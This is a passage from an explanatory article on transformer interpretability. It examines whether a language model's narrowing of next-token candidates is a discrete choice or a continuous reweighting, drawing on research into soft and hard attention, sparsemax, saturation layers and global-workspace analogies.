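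Boosting feed-forward neurons helped little, especially in the smaller models. With three parentheses, boosting five heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0 to 100 percent, while boosting 60 neurons had no effect. Rai and colleagues note that a neuron's fixed list suits at most two versions of the task, while a head can write different things in different prompts. But the comparison understates what feed-forward layers might do as a whole, since 60 neurons are less than 0.1 percent of GPT-2 XL's neurons, while five heads are about 0.4 percent of its heads.

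Adding up contributions to the logits also misses components that work through others. Boosting ten heads raised GPT-2 medium's accuracy to about 100 percent, but when the researchers also boosted five heads that mattered at earlier positions in the prompt, accuracy fell to 4 percent. These five heads can't write to the final prediction directly, but later components depend on their output, and strengthening it seems to have disrupted the computation it normally supports.

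## Is the narrowing a discrete choice or a continuous reweighting?

Heads and neurons can each add any number to the same logits, but we naturally describe the result as a choice, as when we say that a head picks "Mary" or a model settles on option B. Greedy decoding does make a choice, because it outputs one token and discards the rest. Whether a choice also happens inside the network depends on how attention divides its weight among positions and how the ranking of tokens changes from layer to layer.

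### Hard and soft selection

Hard selection gives all the weight to the item with the highest score and exactly zero to every other item, however close its score. Soft selection, such as softmax, gives every item some weight. With scores of 2.0 and 1.9, hard selection gives weights of 1 and 0, and softmax gives 0.52 and 0.48. If the lower score rises to 2.1, hard selection switches to the other item, while the softmax weights change only to 0.48 and 0.52.

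*Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of hard attention by how they treat ties. Unique-hard attention puts all the weight on one position, such as the leftmost of those with the highest score. Average-hard attention divides the weight equally among the positions tied for the highest score.

Standard transformer language models use neither. They give exactly zero attention weight only to later positions, which a mask hides from every head regardless of what the text says. Truncating the distribution before sampling also sets some token probabilities to exactly zero, but that happens outside the network.

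### The gap that one position needs

Softmax can come close to hard selection if one score is far enough ahead. Suppose one position in a text of n positions scores g higher than the other n − 1, which all have the same score. For that position to get 90 percent of the attention,

$$\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + (n-1)} = 0.9 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e^{g} = 9(n-1) \quad\Rightarrow\quad g = \ln\big(9(n-1)\big)$$

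Every tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3 to the necessary gap. If the gap stays the same, the weight falls:

| Positions | Gap needed for 90% | Weight with a gap of 5.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 23% |
| 100,000 | 13.7 | 0.3% |

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that attention must spread out in long enough texts. If a head's highest and lowest scores never differ by more than δ, no position can have a weight above $e^{\delta}/n$, where $n$ is the number of positions the head attends to. The paper also proves that such a δ exists for every head that attends to the whole text, provided that the inputs come from a finite set of vectors, the layers are continuous functions and the temperature is fixed.

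How soon this matters depends on δ. The researchers gave two Gemma models a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the range of scores in each head. In Gemma 2B, the average range was 5.7, the smallest 2.3 and the widest 14.8. With the average range, a head could give one of 4,000 positions at most 7 percent of its weight, even if every other position had the lowest score. With the widest range, it could give one position more than 99 percent. The bound guarantees that no position gets more than 1 percent once the context reaches about 30,000 tokens for the average range, but about 260 million for the widest. So the proof allows some heads to be very sharp at any length people use in practice.

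Sharp attention can still fail much earlier when an input is longer than those in training. Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one attention head to report a property of the largest item in a set of up to 16. It was right 98.6 percent of the time with 16 items, 81.3 percent with 256, 53.8 percent with 1,024 and 12.4 percent with 16,384.

Switching to hard selection after training would not solve this. A head needs large query and key weights to be sharp, and these encourage overfitting, so the wrong item may have the highest score on an unfamiliar input. Hard selection would then give no weight to the right item, which still gets some under softmax. The researchers instead lowered the temperature when the attention was spread out, but this raised accuracy with 1,024 items to only 57.7 percent.

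### Distant rivals and close ones

In practice, the other positions don't all have the same score, and one that scores close to the top position can reduce its weight more than thousands that score far below. If 10,000 positions each score 12 below the top position, the top position gets 94 percent of the weight. If just one of them rises to 0.5 below, the top position gets only 60 percent.

Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, turn this into a general rule. For each gap t, they count the positions whose scores are within t of the highest, including the highest itself. They call this count N(t) and define

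$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\ln N(t)}{t}$$

Suppose a model multiplies all its attention scores by a factor β before the softmax. As the text gets longer, the leading positions become indistinguishable if β is far below a threshold Λ, and nearly all the weight goes to one position if β is far above it. If one position scores Δ above n − 1 equal rivals, Λ is ln n / Δ, so the change happens when the scaled gap βΔ is around ln n, close to the result above.

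Other researchers have reached different rules because they assume different patterns of scores:

- *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) derives a factor that grows with log n for a geometric arrangement of tokens. With normally distributed random scores, the factor grows only with the square root of log n.
- *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) considers tokens scattered at random around the direction of the query in d dimensions. The critical factor is then $n^{2/(d-1)}$. Above it, the head selects the single nearest token, and below it, a growing number of tokens share the weight.

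The best rule also varies between models. Hayase and Karakida tested factors that grow as a power of log n. On texts longer than those in its training, Qwen-7B-Chat predicted best with a power of 2 to 2.5. When the researchers trained a 124-million-parameter model and let it learn the factor for each length, a power of 0.4 to 0.5 fitted best. To tell whether a head is selecting one position, we therefore need to know how many other positions have scores close to that position's, as well as the text length.

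### Attention with exact zeros

Some researchers replace softmax with functions that can give a position exactly no weight. One family is entmax, which compares the scores with a threshold τ:

$$p_i = \big[(\alpha-1)z_i - \tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The brackets turn negative numbers into zero, and the function sets τ so that the weights sum to one. The parameter α, which is greater than 1, controls how many zeros there are. With α = 2, the function is called sparsemax, and the difference from softmax is easy to see:

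| Score | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 29% | 23% | 19% | 16% | 13% |
| Sparsemax | 53% | 33% | 13% | 0% | 0% |

If we add another 1,000 positions with a score of 1.2, the leader's softmax weight falls from 29 to 0.2 percent. Its sparsemax weight stays at 53 percent because the new positions score below the threshold.

In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) proved that sparse attention can stay concentrated at any length, as long as few positions pass the threshold. They also added a learned scale for each head's scores, since a fixed setting may exclude too many positions. After training on sequences of 64 tokens, their model reached 95.3 percent accuracy at 65,000 tokens on a task that requires looking up stored items.

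For a given query, a head eliminates any position below the threshold, which then contributes nothing to that head's output. Other heads and later layers can still read the position's vector from the residual stream, and the position can pass the threshold in the same head for another query. The positions that pass still have continuous weights. If the model uses softmax for its output, every token in the vocabulary also keeps a probability above zero.

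### What proofs about hard attention cover

Researchers often assume hard attention when they prove what transformers can compute. For example, *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) identifies exactly which sets of strings such transformers can recognise when the mask is their only source of information about position. These include the set of strings in which a 1 comes somewhere after a 0, but not the set of strings with an even number of 1s.

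According to the paper, these results do not apply to softmax attention. A soft head can measure a proportion, unlike a hard head that reads a single position. If 500 of 1,000 symbols are 1s and the rest are 0s, a soft head that weights all positions equally can output the average, 0.5. The drawback is that changing one 0 to a 1 raises the average by only 0.001.

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) proves a general version of this drawback: in a soft-attention transformer, any single symbol has little effect on the output when the input is long. The paper also proves firm limits on what hard attention can compute. Proving equally strong limits for soft attention, which the paper does not do, would have settled a major open problem in complexity theory.

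Yang and colleagues proved that soft attention can approximate any average-hard transformer if the model divides its attention scores by a temperature not much lower than the smallest gap between the highest score and the rest. In many published constructions, this gap shrinks as the text gets longer, so the temperature has to fall too. For some kinds of task, position vectors that grow with the length of the text can be used instead of lowering the temperature.

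In one favourable case, the scores fall by at least γ with every step away from the top position, and the soft output differs from the hard one by at most $4e^{-\gamma}$ times the largest value, whatever the length of the text. With γ = 5, the error is at most 2.7 percent of that value. But if the top position is at one end of a 1,000-token text, a drop of 5 per step requires the scores to span about 5,000, and the widest range Veličković and colleagues measured in either Gemma model was 33.

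A proof that hard attention can solve a task applies to an ordinary language model only if the model's attention scores have the gaps and scaling the proof requires. Even then, training may not find that solution.

### "Toy", then "ball", then "ribbon"

Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that once the top-ranked token has stopped changing, the model's remaining layers switch to a separate task of determining the second-ranked token, then the third, and so on. This is the strongest claim that the narrowing is discrete.

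They define the k-th saturation layer as the layer from which the token in k-th place in the logit lens's ranking no longer changes. For example, "toy" might settle in first place in one layer, "ball" in second place in the next and "ribbon" in third place in the one after. In GPT2-XL, on 60,000 tokens of news text, they found that higher places among the top five settled before lower ones on average.

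The order is far from strict. On average, about 59 percent of the pairs of places at a position in the text settled in the predicted order, with pairs that settled in the same layer counted as failures. The researchers also used only positions where first place had settled within the first 85 percent of the layers, to leave enough layers to study. This favours the predicted order, because the other places did not have to meet the same condition.

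Two further experiments tested for the switch itself. In one, a linear classifier predicted from a single state which of five places the model was working on. It was right 91.4 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The training data represented all layers equally in each class, so the classifier could not simply use depth. The same method was right 63.8 percent of the time in an image model and 52.7 percent in a speech model.

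In the other experiment, the researchers paired positions in a text where GPT2-XL's final prediction was the same token but became fixed as the top candidate at different layers. For instance, "artist" became the permanent top candidate at layer 25 for the position "wanted" (its saturation layer), but only at layer 40 for "the". They inserted the layer 25 state from "wanted" into the next layer at "the". Across 200 such pairs, the top candidate often became fixed immediately if the inserted state came from the saturation layer or a later one, but almost never if it came from an earlier layer.

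However, a GPT2-XL with random weights also showed some of this order. About 54 percent of its pairs settled in the predicted order, and a classifier identified the place with 86.1 percent accuracy. This classifier had only three classes, so guessing would give 33 percent. The untrained network can't have learned to determine tokens one after another. Lioubashevski and colleagues conclude that the order comes from the architecture. The high score also makes the trained model's 91.4 percent much weaker evidence for a learned sequence of tasks.

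The insertion experiment also has a simpler explanation. A state from after the saturation layer already ranks "artist" first, and inserting that state carries over the lead. "Artist" may then stay first without any signal to move on. The researchers also measured only whether the top-ranked token stopped changing, not whether the model then began to determine the second.

### The same order without switches

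Unequal gaps between scores can produce the order by themselves. As an illustration, take four tokens and ten layers. Each layer adds 1.4 to "toy", 0.5 to "ball", 0.2 to "ribbon" and 0.1 to "doll". There is also a disturbance: odd layers add an extra 0, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4, in the same order, and even layers subtract these amounts again. The final order is therefore correct after every even layer, and only the odd layers can upset it:

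| After layer | toy | ball | ribbon | doll | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 | doll, ribbon, toy, ball |
| 3 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.7 | toy, doll, ball, ribbon |
| 5 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 | toy, ball, doll, ribbon |
| 7 | 9.8 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 3.1 | toy, ball, doll, ribbon |
| 9 | 12.6 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 3.3 | toy, ball, ribbon, doll |

First place settles at layer 2, second at layer 4 and third at layer 8, although every layer follows the same rule. "Toy" settles first because its lead soon becomes too large for the disturbance to overturn.

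Real predictions often have such gaps. When GPT-2 small completed the bottle-of-milk sentence, "Mary" was far ahead of the next three tokens, which were close together. Random scores also behave this way to some extent. Among many normally distributed scores, the average gap between first and second is about twice the gap between second and third, which could explain the weaker order in the untrained network.

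The two explanations predict different results when the top two tokens are nearly tied and the third is far from both the second and the fourth. Third place should often settle before first if the gaps produce the order in which places settle, but it should still settle after first if the model determines its tokens one after another.

Another of the 2024 findings fits either explanation. When GPT2-XL's top token was wrong, its second token was right 32 percent of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17 percent if it had settled in the last layer. A second token that settles early may have had more layers devoted to it, or it may have a larger lead.

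A ranking can only change in jumps, even when the scores behind it change smoothly. Hu found that, across the layers, the full logit-lens distribution gradually approached the final one, while the top token changed at particular layers.

### Four comparisons

People often explain the narrowing by comparing it with something more familiar. The table applies the same three questions to four such comparisons and to a transformer's forward pass:

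| | Can a rejected candidate return? | Are candidates separate items? | Is anything removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminating suspects | only if the case reopens | yes | yes, from the list |
| Pruning a search tree | no | yes | yes, whole branches |
| Winner-take-all | only if the input changes | yes | losers fall silent |
| Global workspace | yes | yes | contents lose access |
| Transformer forward pass | yes | partly | no |

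Narrowing the candidates is partly like eliminating suspects. When a detective clears one suspect, the others become more likely to be guilty, and lowering the score of "John" likewise makes every other token more probable. But a token can drop down the ranking at one layer and return to the top at a later one, which rarely happens to a suspect who has been cleared.

The residual stream seems to represent only some candidate tokens separately. It has too few numbers for a separate entry for each token, and the scores of similar tokens tend to rise and fall together. But Hu mentions earlier work that found features for several possible rhyme words active at once, before the model had written the line.

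Pruning a search tree means dropping a branch without exploring it further, which saves a chess program a lot of computation. A transformer's output layer still computes a score for every token, so the model saves no computation when "John" becomes less likely. It also doesn't write out the sentence that would follow "John" before it gives that name a lower score. Pruning is a better comparison for what happens between tokens than for what happens within one prediction. Once the software has added "Mary" to the text, every continuation that begins with another word is ruled out, though "John" can still appear in the next sentence.

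**Winner-take-all competition** occurs when units suppress one another until only one is active. Attention weights compete similarly because they must sum to one. The smaller weights never reach zero, but repeated small advantages can have almost the same result. Suppose two interpretations of a word start with shares of 55 and 45 percent, and each layer multiplies the logarithm of the odds between them by 1.3. After ten layers, the shares are 94 and 6 percent. Starting at 45 and 55 instead reverses the result, so a small initial difference determines which interpretation gets nearly all of the share, even though every step is continuous.

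*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found both gradual and abrupt changes in how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents an ambiguous word. The paper used sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. It varied the proportions and measured how close the model's state at that position was to the state for each pure country. In the early layers, the state changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them at a threshold. When the mixture was as ambiguous as possible, the state was close to one country in some sentences and to the other country in others.

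This is good evidence that a model can process an input word in a nearly all-or-none way, but it doesn't show whether the model picks the next word that way.

**Entry to a global workspace** comes from a theory of human consciousness in which many brain processes run in parallel and a few contents at a time enter a shared workspace that all the processes can use. The Jacobian lens gives some support for limited capacity in Sonnet 4.5. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared in the readout at any comma. In a list of animals followed by colours, a single colour word was enough to displace most of the animals. They were missing only from the readout at the current position, and their earlier positions were still available to attention.

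In the brain, entry to the workspace involves "ignition", a sudden, self-amplifying change that persists. The researchers leave open whether the competition they saw in Sonnet 4.5 amounts to this. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, wrote in their commentary that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". They suggested showing a model an image at many levels of contrast. If ignition occurs, the workspace's response should jump once contrast passes some threshold, while the response in earlier layers should rise gradually. At the threshold, the workspace's response should be either strong or absent, with little in between.

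The mixed-country experiment, which the researchers added after the first draft of that commentary, meets part of this test, but two important features of ignition are still missing. The brain keeps selected content active through feedback loops, which a transformer's forward pass lacks. Competition between tasks was also moderate, as Sonnet 4.5 could still do arithmetic while holding a concept in mind, but did it less well.

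Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, tried to measure ignition in eleven models by how steeply a classifier's accuracy rises from layer to layer (β). Accuracy takes about 4.39/β layers to go from 10 to 90 percent of its full rise, so the average β of 113 corresponds to 0.04 layers. With only one measurement per layer, such a rise looks the same as one that takes half a layer. Even the control with shuffled labels, where there was nothing real to find, had an average β of 11.8, or 0.37 layers. The steepness also did not increase with the strength of the input, although the theory had led Rahbar to expect that it would. The index is therefore weak evidence for ignition, and the classifiers detected properties such as grammatical correctness rather than candidates for the next token.

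### When discrete language fits

To say that a head "selects" a position is accurate if hard selection would have given nearly the same output. Suppose the head gives its top position a weight of w and copies the vector $v^*$ from there, and let $\bar v$ be the weighted average of what it copies from the other positions. Replacing its attention with hard selection changes the output by

$$v^* - o = (1-w)\,(v^* - \bar v)$$

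where $o$ is the head's normal output. The change is small if w is close to 1 or if the other positions hold much the same content.

Induction heads on repeated random text often meet the first condition, with weights of around 0.9 or more on the matching position. GPT-2 small's name movers do not, since they put an average weight of only 0.59 on "Mary". If the rest of the weight went to a position with almost nothing to copy, hard selection would make the output 1.7 times as long without changing its direction. "The head selects Mary" would then identify the right name but overstate how much the head raises it. If the rest went to "John", hard selection would also remove the head's support for the wrong name.

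Researchers could test this in a real model by replacing one head's softmax weights with hard ones and comparing the resulting change in the logit difference with the change from removing the head completely. If the first change is only a few percent of the second, that head's narrowing is well described as a discrete choice.

Testing whether a whole circuit makes a discrete choice requires changing its input gradually. In the John and Mary task, researchers could mix the two names at the position of the repeated name and move step by step from "John" to "Mary". If the circuit makes a discrete choice, the logit difference should stay near 3.5 for much of the way and then drop quickly to about −3.5. If it reweights continuously, the difference should fall steadily.

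We have to measure the narrowing by the difference between the candidates' logits, because the final softmax can make a steady change in that difference look like a sudden switch in the probabilities.

The dose experiments with GPT-2 small come close to such a test for the last part of the names circuit. When Ahmad and colleagues gradually weakened and then reversed the signal from two name movers, most of the later heads responded linearly and none behaved like a switch, so reweighting describes these heads better than discrete choice does. The experiment doesn't show whether the earlier steps, which detect that "John" has occurred twice, are equally gradual.
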